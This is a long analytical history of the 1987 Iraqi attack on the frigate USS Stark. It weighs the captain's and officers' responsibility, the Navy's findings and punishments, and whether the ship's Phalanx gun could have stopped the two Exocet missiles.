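Brindel later gave another reason for restraint. In an interview on 4 July 1988, the day after the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, he said that an American warship had nearly done the same a few years earlier, probably in 1985. An AWACS plane had given false information to the captain of the ship, which was in the path of an Iranian 747 carrying pilgrims to Mecca. According to Brindel, the Navy drilled the incident into every commander in the Gulf, and senior defence officials urged extreme restraint toward unknown aircraft. The Miami Herald reported, in a story collected by Time, that the Navy could not immediately confirm his claim.

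The story is plausible, and if true it makes Brindel's caution easier to understand. A captain who had heard it several times would have been slow to fire a Standard missile at a radar contact just because an AWACS crew called it hostile. But an airliner at cruising height is miles above the reach of a Phalanx, so the episode has little to do with which mode the gun was in. It also gives no reason to delay a warning, because the natural response to the risk of misidentifying an aircraft is to radio it sooner.

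The timing also counts somewhat against pressure for restraint as an explanation. Late in 1987 Brindel published a long defence of his conduct in two military newspapers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, he admitted deficiencies in the watch but mainly blamed radars and electronics that "did not function as advertised". The article's account of his defence mentions no pressure for restraint. Excessive caution became a much more appealing excuse after another captain shot down an airliner. It is a different explanation from faulty sensors, but the two are compatible, because a crew can be both badly informed and reluctant to shoot.

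### Authority and expectation

The Naval Institute's 1988 essay makes a better objection to Sharp's opinion that the rules were sufficient: "Authority, however, does not equal expectation." Brindel had the authority to make his officers act earlier and more forcefully, but everything around him suggested that his superiors did not expect him to use force against an Iraqi. His ship was new to the Gulf, and its crew came to share the view of people who had been there longer that the Americans were in control and the AWACS had the airspace covered. The essay suggests that the initial briefing may have encouraged a general restraint, which made the crew slower to respond to a threat and perhaps even to recognise one.

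A rule that allows force is weak evidence of a duty to use it when everyone senior seems to hope that nobody will. People learn what an organisation wants from what it praises and worries about as well as from its written orders, and an officer who shot down a friendly Iraqi aircraft by mistake could expect little sympathy. This makes it harder to blame the officers for not shooting.

The objection is much weaker against the charge that Stark was unprepared. The rules required warnings, and the command had written the script for them. No one would have reprimanded Brindel for keeping an operator at the Phalanx panel, arming the chaff launchers or putting the gun in manual, none of which could have hurt a friendly aircraft. The restraint that the essay describes explains at most why the crew felt no urgency about these precautions.

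Automatic mode falls in between. It could in principle kill an innocent person without any further decision by the crew, so a captain who shared the command's worries might well hesitate to use it. The essay argues that Moncrief should have selected automatic when the aircraft turned toward the ship, while also locking on the fire-control radar and altering course. This is a much more modest demand than leaving the gun in automatic all the time, because the gun would have been free to fire for only a few minutes, with a known aircraft approaching. Summers's point about friendly traffic is a weak objection to this proposal. But the proposal depended on someone noticing the turn, and the watch missed it for about two minutes.

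### What Coontz did

The best evidence of what a careful crew would have done comes from Coontz, the destroyer that was relaying the aircraft's position on 17 May. Coontz had recently encountered another Iraqi Mirage. According to the 1988 essay, when that Mirage came within 39 miles, the crew radioed the pilot to identify himself. While waiting for an answer, they turned the ship broadside so that its weapons could bear on the aircraft, put a Standard missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned toward the ship.

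Sources differ on the date of the encounter. The essay puts it three days before the attack on Stark, while the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*, citing the House committee's report, says "several weeks earlier". The newspaper may have been counting back from June rather than from the attack, which could explain part of the difference. The Sharp report gives some support to the essay's date, since it records an Iraqi attack flight in the central Gulf on 14 May. Cox says only that it was a dangerous encounter in the same vicinity. The date affects how recent the lesson was, but either way an American crew had handled such an approach under the same rules before Stark had to.

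Stark compares badly with Coontz. By the distances in Sharp's chronology, the aircraft that attacked Stark came within 39 miles, the distance at which Coontz had called, at about 2104. A call then would have come roughly three minutes before the first launch. Stark's radar operator wanted to call even sooner. Stark also held the same course from first radar contact until the second missile hit, and its crew did not arm the chaff launchers until the last minute or so.

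Coontz's conduct also weakens the argument that the atmosphere in the Gulf made readiness unthinkable. Its crew served under the same command as Stark's, with the same friendly Iraqi aircraft overhead. They prepared for an attack by having a missile on the rail, but they did not fire it or start an incident. One example cannot show how most ships behaved, but it does show that a captain could take precautions without firing on anyone.

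The Coontz encounter is weaker evidence of whether those precautions worked. The Mirage never turned toward the ship, so Coontz's crew did not face the choice that Moncrief faced at 2105. The radio call may have kept the pilot away, or he may never have been interested in the ship.

The Coontz example shows almost nothing about automatic mode. The essay's list of what the ship did doesn't mention a Phalanx, and it is not clear that Coontz had one. Weinberger told Congress in June 1987 that the ships of the Middle East Force "will all be equipped" with the gun, which suggests that some were not yet. Every step on the list left the decision to fire with a person. When the House committee's report came out, its chairman, Les Aspin, said that Stark should have warned the aircraft much sooner and turned broadside to it. Those steps would also have left the decision to fire with a person. Coontz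 is therefore good evidence of a duty to warn and prepare, but not of a duty to let the gun fire by itself.

### How the rules changed

The day after the attack, the White House announced that the President had ordered American ships in the area to a higher state of alert (Reagan Library, 1987). The government would notify Iran and Iraq that the ships would fire on any of their aircraft flying in a pattern that indicated hostile intent, unless the aircraft gave adequate notice of its intentions. An Iraqi pilot on a routine mission, who before the attack could expect an American ship to call him first and assume he was friendly, now had to explain himself or risk being shot down.

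According to Weinberger's June report, the commander on the scene could declare an aircraft hostile and engage it with any means available, but only with as much force as needed to remove the threat. Anything beyond that required approval from the highest level of government in Washington. American and Iraqi officials were working out procedures for identifying each other's forces. In September 1987 the Navy reissued its notice to airmen, which warned that aircraft in the Gulf should be ready to identify themselves on particular frequencies and could be at risk if they did not answer.

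Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the revision a year later in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He wrote that the new rules "clarified" commanders' authority to act against hostile intent. He also wrote that the command had stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their units and people.

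The new rules, as Crowe describes them, were mostly a change of emphasis, which may explain why the government replaced the old ones so quickly even if they were sufficient, as Sharp thought. Summers took the delay in changing them as evidence that the fault lay higher up. But the rules that Stark carried already included the responsibility to protect the ship and the authority to act against an imminent attack. According to the Naval Institute's 1989 article, Navy Regulations had recognised a right of pre-emptive self-defence since 1973. The duty that the Navy blamed Brindel for breaching therefore existed before the attack. However, a command that has to make a responsibility "unambiguous" is conceding that some of its captains had found it ambiguous, which gives the argument about expectation some support.

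The published accounts of the new rules concern aircraft, and none includes an instruction for captains to leave the Phalanx in automatic. The most relevant instruction in Weinberger's report required a ship to go to general quarters, with the whole crew at battle stations, whenever an aircraft approached it in a threatening way. It is unclear whether this already applied in May. Stark sounded general quarters only after the first missile hit. If the crew had done so when the aircraft turned, someone should have been at the Phalanx panel, able to choose a mode.

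## What the Navy held against the captain and his officers

The Navy blamed Brindel mainly for letting the ship get into a state in which nobody could give the order to defend it, or carry it out, in time. He had little chance to give any order himself, because he was in his cabin for the last twelve minutes before the first missile hit and nobody told him that the radar had picked up the aircraft. Moncrief was in the CIC making the decisions, so he also had to answer for what he did in those minutes.

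The case against Captain Brindel is that at 2108 the Phalanx had no operator, the weapons control officer was only just sitting down at his console, and Brindel thought his ship was readier than it was. It is not that he should have switched the gun to automatic at that moment.

### The captain

By about 2045 Brindel knew that an Iraqi aircraft some 120 miles away was flying a ship attack profile toward his ship. At 2055 he knew that the ship's combat information center did not have it on radar. About two minutes later he went to his cabin, and the findings released by the U.S. Navy record no further contact between him and the watch until after the first hit.

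According to Sharp's chronology, the aircraft came about 50 miles closer between 2045 and 2058, or nearly four miles a minute. At that rate it would be within 38 miles, the nominal range of an Exocet, about eight minutes later, at 2106. It got there about two minutes sooner. It is uncertain how much of this Brindel could have worked out, because the Navy blacked out the last position he remembered. But Coontz was reporting the aircraft every three to five minutes, and Brindel was following those reports closely enough to ask why Stark's own radar did not show it.

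Brindel's decision to go to his cabin is defensible. The cabin was on the same deck as the CIC, just forward of it. He had told Moncrief to watch the aircraft, and his question about the radar had just led an operator to change its setting. A captain can't stand every watch himself, and Brindel could expect a call when the radar detected something.

The strength of that defence depends partly on whether the captain had left an order to call him, and the published findings do not mention one. The captain of the destroyer Fitzgerald was asleep when it collided with a merchant ship in 2017. According to an article in War on the Rocks, his explicit orders required the bridge watch to notify him several times that night, and they didn't. Such an order shifts much of the blame to the watch. Without one, a captain relies on the watch to recognise danger, and Stark's watch did not see any until it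 was too late.

The case against Brindel is stronger on the ship's state of alert. He believed it was Condition III Yellow, while his watch believed it was the lower White. Sharp's finding concerns what each man believed, and the legible text does not establish which state anyone had formally set. Brindel may have ordered Yellow without the order reaching this watch, or he may only have assumed it. Either way, making sure the watch knows how ready it is supposed to be is an ordinary part of a captain's job. Brindel had talked to the watch in the CIC about the aircraft at 2015, and a question about the weapons then might have revealed the difference.

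The full-power engine run, which began nine minutes after Brindel heard about the aircraft, also counts against him, though less. In an interview reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Brindel Quoted* (1987), he conceded that the crew's attention had been "less than what you would want" in that area, but said that he and Gajan had not been totally immersed in the test.

### The tactical action officer

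According to Sharp's summary, the watch at first assumed that the aircraft would pass no closer than 11 nautical miles. At 2102 the radar operator told Moncrief that it would pass within four, but a minute later Moncrief told the operator to wait before sending a warning. According to the summary, he gave "little or no credence" to the possibility that the pilot would attack indiscriminately, even though the aircraft was known to be able to fire an Exocet.

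Moncrief misjudged the pilot and also failed to prepare the ship's defences. He did not get anyone to the weapons control console until about 2107, he left the Phalanx in standby, and he never assigned a weapon to the aircraft. His efforts in the last two minutes came too late.

The essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 1988 suggests that he could easily have locked a fire-control radar on to the aircraft when it turned. The pilot might have missed a radio call, but he could not have ignored the radar. This seems right about the pilot's attention, but locking on was also more threatening than a radio call. An officer worried about provoking an Iraqi pilot might have wanted to try the radio first, which was a reason to have used it at 2103.

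Moncrief has a partial excuse regarding the Phalanx, because nobody had told him that its operator had left. He may have thought that the operator was still at the panel and could quickly ready the gun when ordered. That would excuse him for not finding a replacement, but not for failing to give the order.

### The executive officer

Gajan, who had written authority to take over from Moncrief, was in the CIC for about the last five minutes. Sharp found that he did nothing to inform himself of the situation after he came in, so he saw nothing wrong with how the watch was handling the aircraft. He did not redirect Moncrief or have anyone summon Brindel.

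Sharp faulted Gajan for not asking what was happening, so ignorance is a poor excuse. Gajan was the ship's second in command, he was standing in its CIC, and the officer he had come to see was visibly busy. He would have learned that an Iraqi attack aircraft was approaching if he had asked Moncrief a single question.

Gajan did act near the end. At about 2109, by Sharp's chronology, Moncrief said "Fine" to a proposal from a fire-control technician, and Gajan agreed, saying, "Let him know who we are." The Navy blacked out the proposal, but it was probably to lock a fire-control radar on to the aircraft, which a technician did in the same minute. A lieutenant commander, almost certainly Gajan, then began telling the force's headquarters by radio that someone had locked on to the ship twice, but the transmission broke off. By then Gajan evidently understood what was happening, so the finding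 that he took no steps to inform himself fits the first few minutes better than the last one.

Gajan had also only recently joined Stark, according to the Los Angeles Times. That may explain some deference to a watch he did not know well, but it hardly explains his silence.

### The empty positions

When the aircraft began its attack run, nobody was at the weapons control officer's console or the Phalanx controls. According to the Naval Institute essay, Condition III required men at every weapon and sensor station.

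The weapons console was empty because of how the watch was organised. The ensign was both weapons control officer and CIC watch officer. He had written qualifications for both jobs, but the console would be empty whenever he was doing his other work, unless someone else covered it. The findings do not record who decided that one man should do both. The arrangement was a standing weakness that the captain could have noticed on any visit to the CIC.

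The Phalanx operator's absence was closer to an accident, though it lasted nearly twenty minutes. At about 2104 the senior fire-control technician sent a seaman to find him and bring him back on watch. This was a minute before the aircraft turned toward the ship and about three minutes before Moncrief noticed the turn. An enlisted man therefore tried to get the position filled before any officer took steps to ready the weapons, but the operator did not get back in time.

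His absence mattered so much because the gun was in standby and someone had to change its mode. Leaving it in standby was also riskier with his seat empty.

The Naval Institute essay describes other signs of slackness. The heavy machine guns were not loaded, and the sailor assigned to one of them was lying down. An operator of the radar-warning receiver had switched off its audible missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him. None of these lapses would prove much alone, but so many at once, with an attack flight known to be on the way, are better evidence about the captain's standards than any one decision that evening.

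### What Sharp concluded

The Navy released a censored version of the report on 15 October 1987. The Los Angeles Times quoted Sharp as writing that Brindel had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and had allowed the ship's readiness against air attack to "disintegrate" until the CIC team could not defend it. Another story in the paper reported that the investigators charged him with "laxness" and attributed the damage to serious command deficiencies. A Miami Herald story collected by Time quoted two more phrases, the "total collapse" of the ship's fighting capabilities and a "cascade of failures".

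These are judgments about how Brindel had run the ship. He is not blamed in any of the quoted passages for failing to order the Phalanx into automatic, or for any other order that night.

"Disintegrate" also implies that Stark had once been readier, but the legible findings contain little evidence of a decline. Apart from some overdue work on the Phalanx and a fault in it that Brindel had not reported, they mostly cover one evening. Sharp may have described the decline in the opinions that the Navy later blacked out. Without those, outsiders can check that the ship was unready on 17 May, but not whether it had become so under a negligent captain.

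Some of the findings were in the captain's favour. Under Brindel, Stark was well prepared to fight fires. Each of its three repair parties had 24 fully qualified men, when the manning document required 18 or 19. The ship carried 331 canisters for the crew's breathing apparatus, against an allowance of 108, and had done 96 per cent of its scheduled maintenance on damage-control equipment. If Brindel was lax, it was about air defence in particular, which suggests that he did not expect to need it.

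Brindel rejected the conclusion that November, blaming his radars and electronics more than his watch.

### Accountability and dereliction

Three days after the attack, a reporter asked Brindel whether he felt guilty. He said he did not know whether it was his fault, an operator's fault "or an act of God", the Los Angeles Times reported. Under Navy tradition, such uncertainty does little to excuse a captain. An official explaining the case to the newspaper in June said the bottom line was that "the commanding officer is responsible for his ship". The U.S. Naval Institute's *Surface Forces Are Ready* says that Brindel knew when he took command that he would be held accountable if anything went wrong.

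The tradition that a captain answers for his ship can be very strict. In 1969 the American destroyer Frank E. Evans collided with the Australian aircraft carrier Melbourne. The officer in charge on the destroyer's bridge had misread a signal and had not told his captain about the manoeuvre. Stars and Stripes (1988) reports that the court of inquiry held the junior officer responsible for the accident, but a court-martial still found the captain guilty of negligence. Captains are not always punished, however. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* (1988) reported that Admiral Crowe said the captain of Vincennes had "acted reasonably".

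Dereliction of duty is a narrower idea. It is a crime under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces, and the prosecution has to prove three things:

1. The accused had certain duties. These can come from a statute, a regulation, an order, a standard procedure or the custom of the service.
2. He knew of the duties, or reasonably should have known.
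3. He was derelict in them, because he wilfully or negligently failed to perform them, or performed them with culpable inefficiency.

Negligence here means taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. Inefficiency is culpable if there is no reasonable excuse for it. Ineptitude alone is not a crime, and the standard example is a recruit who tries hard on the rifle range but still fails to qualify.

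Harm is not one of the three elements of the offence, so a prosecutor did not have to show that the Stark would have shot down the missiles if it had been better prepared. The officers could have been guilty even if both missiles had missed.

The first two elements are easy to establish against Brindel. The rules of engagement made him responsible for protecting his ship, and he had attended a briefing on the Iraqi flights the day before. A trial would have centred on the third element. His lawyers could have blamed others for each lapse: a qualified officer had the watch, a technician let the operator leave, and the men in the CIC misunderstood the alert. They could also have argued that Brindel honestly believed the ship was at Yellow.

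Brindel could have been negligent even if he acted honestly, because negligence doesn't require bad intent. The test is whether a prudent captain in his position would have checked. Such a captain probably would have, with an attack flight approaching and his own radar not showing it. There was therefore a real case against Brindel, but it depended on many small failures taken together, and a court might have been unwilling to convict him on that basis.

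Moncrief's position was worse. The command required its ships to warn approaching aircraft and supplied the wording. When a subordinate reminded him of this at 2103, he said to wait. He could argue that he meant to send the warning later. He could also argue that he was inexperienced rather than careless, although Brindel had certified him as competent to fight the ship and letting an operator make a radio call required little skill.

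The Phalanx is a weaker basis for a charge against him. No legible order set the gun's mode, so a prosecutor would have had to infer the duty from more general orders. The mode was good evidence of unreadiness, but the delayed warning was probably the simplest thing to prove.

### The punishments

Sharp's board recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief and a lesser, non-judicial punishment for Gajan, Stars and Stripes (1987) reported in June. An official told the paper that Gajan, the executive officer, was less directly responsible. On 19 June the Navy removed all three men from their posts, citing a "lack of confidence in their performance". None of them faced a court-martial, although defense officials had privately told the Miami Herald that all three were certain to, according to the story collected by Time.

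Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, made the decision. On 27 July he held an admiral's mast, a disciplinary hearing in which a senior officer reviews evidence of misconduct and can punish it without a trial. Brindel and Moncrief gave up their right to a court-martial and did not attend. Each accepted accountability in writing for the ship's lack of readiness and the inadequate measures to protect it. The basic charge was negligence in the performance of official duties, according to *Stark's Captain says probes should have checked others* (Black, 1987). Kelso gave both men letters of reprimand.

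Kelso also published his reasons, which the Los Angeles Times called an unusual step. Putting together the lists in Los Angeles Times' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won’t Be Court-Martialed* (1987) and the other reports, he gave at least these:

- The direct cause of the deaths and damage was Iraq's unprovoked attack.
- The ship's readiness was unsatisfactory, but the attack was unexpected and came from a source "considered not likely" to be hostile.
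- Both officers had acted heroically in saving the ship and preventing more deaths.
- Long trials would have added to the families' grief and to the stress on the crew.
- A trial was unlikely to bring out new facts.

Gajan and Moncrief both received the Navy and Marine Corps Medal for their heroism in directing the firefighting. That heroism and the families' grief are reasons for mercy, but they have no bearing on whether the officers were negligent.

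Kelso's point that the attack was unexpected is relevant to fault, but it is only half right. Although a deliberate attack was unlikely, the command had warned Stark about an indiscriminate one, and that is what happened. Surprise is a weak excuse for an officer who discounts a danger his superiors have warned him about.

Kelso's prediction that a trial would produce no new facts is plausible for events on board, since Sharp's team had already questioned everyone who mattered. It is less plausible for events higher in the chain of command, which Sharp had left out. Defence lawyers would have had strong reason to call the force's commander and ask what he had really expected his captains to do about Iraqi aircraft. Avoiding a trial spared the commander that questioning, though Kelso did not list this among his reasons and there is no evidence that it influenced him.

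| Officer | Main omission | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brindel, captain | Let the ship become unready for air attack | Court-martial | Reprimand; retirement at a lower rank |
| Moncrief, TAO | Discounted the threat, delayed the warning and readied the weapons too late | Court-martial | Reprimand; resignation |
| Gajan, executive officer | Did not ask what was happening or step in | Non-judicial punishment | Letter of admonition; removal from his post |

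A naval officer told Black that a reprimand ended an officer's career. Brindel asked to retire, but he had to do so as a commander because he had become a captain only in January and needed three years in the rank to retire with it. Black puts his pension at roughly $24,700 a year, against about $31,800 if he had been able to serve longer as a captain. Officials estimated the loss at more than $100,000 over his lifetime. That looks low, since at $7,000 a year the loss would reach $100,000 in a little over fourteen years, before he turned 60. The U.S. Naval Register reportedly lists him as retiring as a captain in October 1990, which conflicts with the Navy's announcement and with the Miami Herald's report that he left late in 1987.

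Moncrief, who was 32 and had served about eight years, resigned and lost any chance of a naval pension. His captain lost less, keeping more than three-quarters of the pension he might have had.

Kelso sent Gajan's case to a lower level of command because he considered Gajan less culpable. Rear Admiral David Bennett gave Gajan a letter of admonition for dereliction of duty. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Navy removed Gajan from his post on Stark "for cause" but let him stay in the service and assigned him to a destroyer squadron at Mayport. The press reports of these punishments do not mention the ensign, although he was also a formal party to the investigation.

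Because the Navy settled the cases this way, no court ruled on whether leaving a ship's defences unready amounted to dereliction. The officers admitted in writing that they were accountable for unreadiness, but their admission sets no legal standard for which mode a Phalanx should be in.

The Fitzgerald collision produced a similar result thirty years later. Navy Times' *Worse than you thought* (2019) reports that one officer, Coppock, pleaded guilty to dereliction at a court-martial. The Navy also charged the captain and the lieutenant who ran the CIC, but dropped the charges in 2019 without a trial.

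### Whether the blame stopped too low

On the day of his punishment, Brindel told the San Diego Union that the investigation "didn't go high enough". He was disappointed that the Navy had blamed him without scrutinising his superiors. He would not elaborate much, but said as an example that the Pacific Fleet, unlike the Atlantic Fleet, did not allow its ships to do engineering training such as the full-power run in the Gulf.

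Brindel's example of the engine test is stronger than it first appears, because Admiral Kelso, who was deciding his punishment, commanded the Atlantic Fleet and was responsible for the practice Brindel was criticising. Still, the fleet's policy allowed this distraction in the Gulf but did not require Brindel to test the engines while an Iraqi attack flight was heading south. He could presumably have delayed the test for an hour.

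In May, before any findings were out, Summers had placed the blame higher up. He faulted the commander of the Seventh Fleet for letting the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk leave before its replacement, Constellation, was on station, which left the Middle East Force without air cover. Above all, he blamed the Pentagon, the White House and Congress for signaling American interest with a token force of about seven small warships that was too weak to deter anyone. He thought Congress should start by asking why Stark was there at all.

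Questions about carrier air cover and the strength of the fleet may be good ones about policy, but they have little to do with what went wrong in Stark's combat information center. Fighters from a carrier would have helped only if someone had been willing to send them against an Iraqi aircraft that everyone thought was friendly. A stronger fleet would not obviously have deterred this pilot, who on the American account was not trying to hit an American ship. Stark's Phalanx would still have had no operator if more ships had been in the Gulf.

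The Naval Institute essay spreads the blame more widely still. After considering whether the fault lay with the captain, the TAO, the force's commander or a shared habit of discounting the threat, it blames the culture of a peacetime navy. The essay argues that such a navy passes over aggressive officers for command because it needs diplomats, and then sends "mentally disarmed men into harm's way".

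The essay's own examples fit the idea of a peacetime mentality badly. At the Battle of Savo Island in August 1942, an American destroyer missed a Japanese force passing within 10,000 yards, although the United States had been at war for eight months. The essay argues that a peacetime mentality takes months to wear off, but an explanation that covers both peacetime and the ninth month of a world war is hard to test. In another example, a British warship fired on the American frigate Chesapeake in 1807 before the frigate's commodore, James Barron, had cleared the decks for action. A court-martial convicted Barron of that omission and suspended him for five years, so the Navy was already holding commanders responsible for being unready in peacetime, whatever its culture.

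A stronger case against Brindel's superiors is that they could perhaps have arranged procedures with Iraq to prevent such an attack. The command had recognised the danger of an indiscriminate attack by February, when its staff briefed Stark. Within weeks of the attack, which killed 37, American and Iraqi officials agreed on detailed procedures to prevent another, the Los Angeles Times reported in June. No frigate captain could have negotiated such an agreement, and it might have protected every ship in the Gulf, including any with a man away from his post.

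The nearest thing to an official reply is Admiral Trost's endorsement, which approved Sharp's focus on the ship and left the chain of command to others. That is a fair defence of Sharp, whose task was to explain what happened on one ship, but it does not fully answer Brindel. Trost described the outstanding question as which command structure would best control the force's ships. Brindel had complained about what particular people above him had done, and an inquiry into command structure can finish without judging any of them.

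The Navy accepted that some things needed fixing outside the ship, but the people who lost their careers were all from Stark. General Crist undertook to carry out several of Sharp's recommendations himself, and Trost sent others to the fleet commanders and to the commands responsible for supplies, ship systems and training.

Brindel and Moncrief were still at fault even though their superiors shared the blame. The crew of USS Coontz had the same superiors and had prepared for an Iraqi approach anyway. But the failings the Navy punished do not fully explain why Stark was vulnerable.

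### Iraq's liability

Sharp also recommended a claim against Iraq for all the damage, including compensation for the dead and injured, the cost of restoring the ship, and the crew's personal possessions. Trost noted in his endorsement that the Secretary of the Navy was already compiling the records for it.

The United States could consistently punish the officers and seek compensation from Iraq. Iraq was liable because its pilot had fired on a neutral warship in international waters. The two governments therefore argued over the ship's position, which Sharp found to be 20 nautical miles outside Iran's declared war zone. The officers owed a duty to their Navy and crew wherever the ship was.

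In 1989 Iraq agreed to pay about $27 million for the 37 deaths. Under a broader agreement that came into force in 2011, Iraq paid $400 million to settle Americans' claims against Saddam Hussein's government. Neither payment was a finding about Stark's readiness.

Kelso partly blurred this distinction when he cited Iraq's responsibility for the attack as a reason for leniency. That is a good reason not to treat Brindel and Moncrief as if they had killed 37 men, but it does not make their duty to be ready less important, because a warship carries defences in case somebody else does something wrong.

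## Whether automatic fire would have stopped the missiles

Blaming Brindel and Moncrief for the 37 deaths, and not only for being unready, requires showing that at least some of the men would probably have lived if the two officers had done their duty. For the Phalanx, the question is whether the gun, left in automatic, would have shot down two Exocets arriving less than half a minute apart.

Sharp concluded that Stark could have defended itself with the warning and weapons it had, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Ill-Equipped to Fight a Restricted War in Gulf*. The House Armed Services Committee, however, thought that the crew could not have ruled out a hit, although steps they did not take could have made one less likely, according to a Miami Herald story collected by Time. Neither conclusion is about the Phalanx alone or includes a probability.

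### How long the crew had

At 600 miles an hour, an Exocet covers about 0.145 nautical miles a second. The first missile, fired from 22.5 nautical miles away, therefore needed about 155 seconds to reach the ship. The second, fired from about 15.5 nautical miles away, needed about 107 seconds.

The reported intervals between the missiles are consistent with these figures. According to the Los Angeles Times, Rogers's inquiry in Baghdad found that the pilot fired the missiles 70 seconds apart and that they struck 25 seconds apart. Adding the 70-second gap to the second missile's calculated flight time of 107 seconds puts its impact 177 seconds after the first launch and 22 seconds after the first hit. That is close to Rogers's figure and within Sharp's range of 20 to 30 seconds.

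Sharp put the first launch at 2107 and both hits at 2109, but a missile launched more than about 25 seconds after 2107 would have arrived after 2110. Rogers's narrative puts the hits at about 2110, so they probably came close to the change from 2109 to 2110.

The crew had more than twice as much time as analysts estimated in the first days after the attack. Officials thought then that the pilot had fired from only 11 or 12 miles away, and analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times put the missiles' flight time at one minute. The mistake about the distance may have come from Stark's radio calls, which gave the aircraft's distance as 12 miles, probably when both missiles were already in the air.

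The Phalanx gun had far less time, because an Exocet crosses the last mile in six seconds. At 3,000 rounds a minute, the gun could fire about 300 rounds in that time. Two missiles arriving 22 seconds apart are separated by about 6,400 yards, so the gun could have finished firing at the first before the second came within its usual search range of 6,000 yards. Firing 300 rounds at each would still have left more than a third of a full magazine.

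The gun took three seconds to react, so to get those six seconds it had to be in automatic by the time the missile was about 2,900 yards, or ten seconds, away. Each second of delay after that would have lost 50 rounds.

The crew could not count on recognising a missile that early. In *Ataque al USS "Stark"* (1988), the Chilean naval officer Covacevich Castex used press reports to reconstruct what the lookouts saw. A bright flash in the distance was followed by a small blue dot wobbling on the horizon, which grew into a ball of blue flame. The flash could have given more than two minutes' warning to someone who recognised it, but a lookout realised that a missile was coming only seconds before it hit. Automatic fire is therefore dependable only if someone selects it before anyone knows that a missile is coming.

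There were several chances to enable the automatic defences. The times below count back from the first hit, and those before the launch are accurate only to about a minute.

| Moment | Time left | What the watch could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Radar contact at 70 miles | 11 minutes | Replace the missing operator, choose a mode and change course |
| Radar operator asks to warn the pilot | 6 minutes | The same |
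| Aircraft turns toward the ship | 4 minutes | Select automatic and turn the ship |
| First launch | 2 minutes 35 seconds | The same, if someone gives the orders at once |
| Second launch | 1 minute 25 seconds | Select automatic and make at least part of a turn |
| First missile 6,000 yards away | 20 seconds | Select automatic, if someone is already at the panel |
| First missile 2,000 yards away | 7 seconds | Almost nothing |

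According to Naval Gazing (2025), a Phalanx needs time to start its computers, run self-tests and warm up its hydraulics. But if the gun was in standby all evening, as Sharp found, most of the warm-up should already have been done.

### The blind arc

Stark's Phalanx stood near the stern, on the roof of the helicopter hangar, with the superstructure in front of it. Covacevich Castex says it had a blind arc of about 30 degrees on either side of the bow. According to findings released by the U.S. Navy, the missiles approached from about 270 degrees true while the ship was heading 300. That put them about 30 degrees to port of the bow, almost exactly at the edge of the blind arc.

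Whether the gun could have engaged the missiles at all depends on a few degrees of bearing, and the evidence is not that precise. The lookouts' statements, as Covacevich Castex reports them, put the missiles between 10 and 30 degrees off the bow, inside the gun's blind arc. The first missile's path through the hull suggests about 35 degrees, just outside it.

Stark's radio calls suggest an even wider angle. The operator told the pilot that the ship was on a bearing of 078 degrees from him, and then 076, which puts the aircraft 42 to 44 degrees off the port bow. But the pilot may already have been turning away, so his position then is only a rough guide to where his missiles came from.

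Covacevich Castex thinks the blind arc is the most likely reason the Phalanx detected nothing, but he believed Moncrief had switched the gun to manual about a minute before the first hit. If Sharp was right that the gun was on standby, the blind arc is not needed to explain why it did not respond.

A turn to starboard would have removed the doubt. Turning 60 degrees, from a heading of 300 to due north, would have put the missiles directly off the port side, and half that turn would have moved them well clear of the arc. At only one degree a second, the full turn would have taken a minute. Stark had just finished a full-power run, so it had plenty of speed for turning. Moncrief noticed the aircraft's approach at about the time of the first launch. If he had called for a turn then, the ship could have finished it with more than a minute to spare.

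Pentagon officials told the Los Angeles Times that Sharp's investigation had focused on why the officers did not follow standard procedure and turn the ship so that its defences could fire. According to the essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the Phalanx gun "might have countered both missiles" if it had been in automatic and the ship had been broadside to the attacker.

### The condition of the gun

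The Phalanx was also known to fail one of its routine operability tests intermittently, according to findings released by the U.S. Navy. Technicians later traced the failures to a badly connected wire in the circuit of the elevation resolver, a sensor that measures how far up or down the gun is pointing. The fault was still there when Stark sailed on 17 May.

Brindel and the head of the ship's combat systems department both knew about the failures, but they did not send a casualty report, which ships use to tell higher command about defective equipment. Brindel gave two reasons: his combat systems officer had told him that the gun worked in "Battle Short", a setting that keeps equipment running by overriding its protective cut-outs, and the part that the crew thought was defective was already on order. The crew seem to have misdiagnosed the problem, since a new part would not have reconnected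 the wire.

In the week after the attack, unnamed Navy technicians claimed that Stark had left port with a Phalanx gun that needed a computer part that was unavailable, and they seem to have been nearly right. An official told the Los Angeles Times that he had no evidence for this, and that the ship's routine readiness report that Sunday had mentioned no problem with the gun. But Brindel had chosen not to report the problem, so the report is poor evidence that the gun was working.

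It is hard to tell how much the wire would have mattered. The first missile hit about ten feet above the waterline, so a small error in elevation could have sent the rounds into the sea or over the missile. The gun corrected its own aim, which might have compensated for a steady error, but an intermittent one would have been harder to correct.

The crew had also not fired the gun since 22 March, eight weeks before the attack. The maintenance schedule called for a roughly monthly pre-action calibration, in which the crew fire the gun to check and adjust its aim. Some of them wrongly believed that this was allowed only in approved gunnery areas. The missed calibration was probably a smaller problem than the wire. A gun slightly out of calibration would waste the start of its burst and then correct itself, but the burst could last only six seconds, which left little time for correction.

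The U.S. Naval Institute essay, however, found no evidence that the gun was inoperable. A source quoted by the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times said, "If they had flipped the switch to automatic, it would have worked." But the source, who spoke before Sharp's hearings began, added that the gun might not have been fully functional in every mode. I would put more weight on the opinion of Brindel's combat systems officer, who knew this particular gun, but that opinion was only that it worked with its cut-outs overridden.

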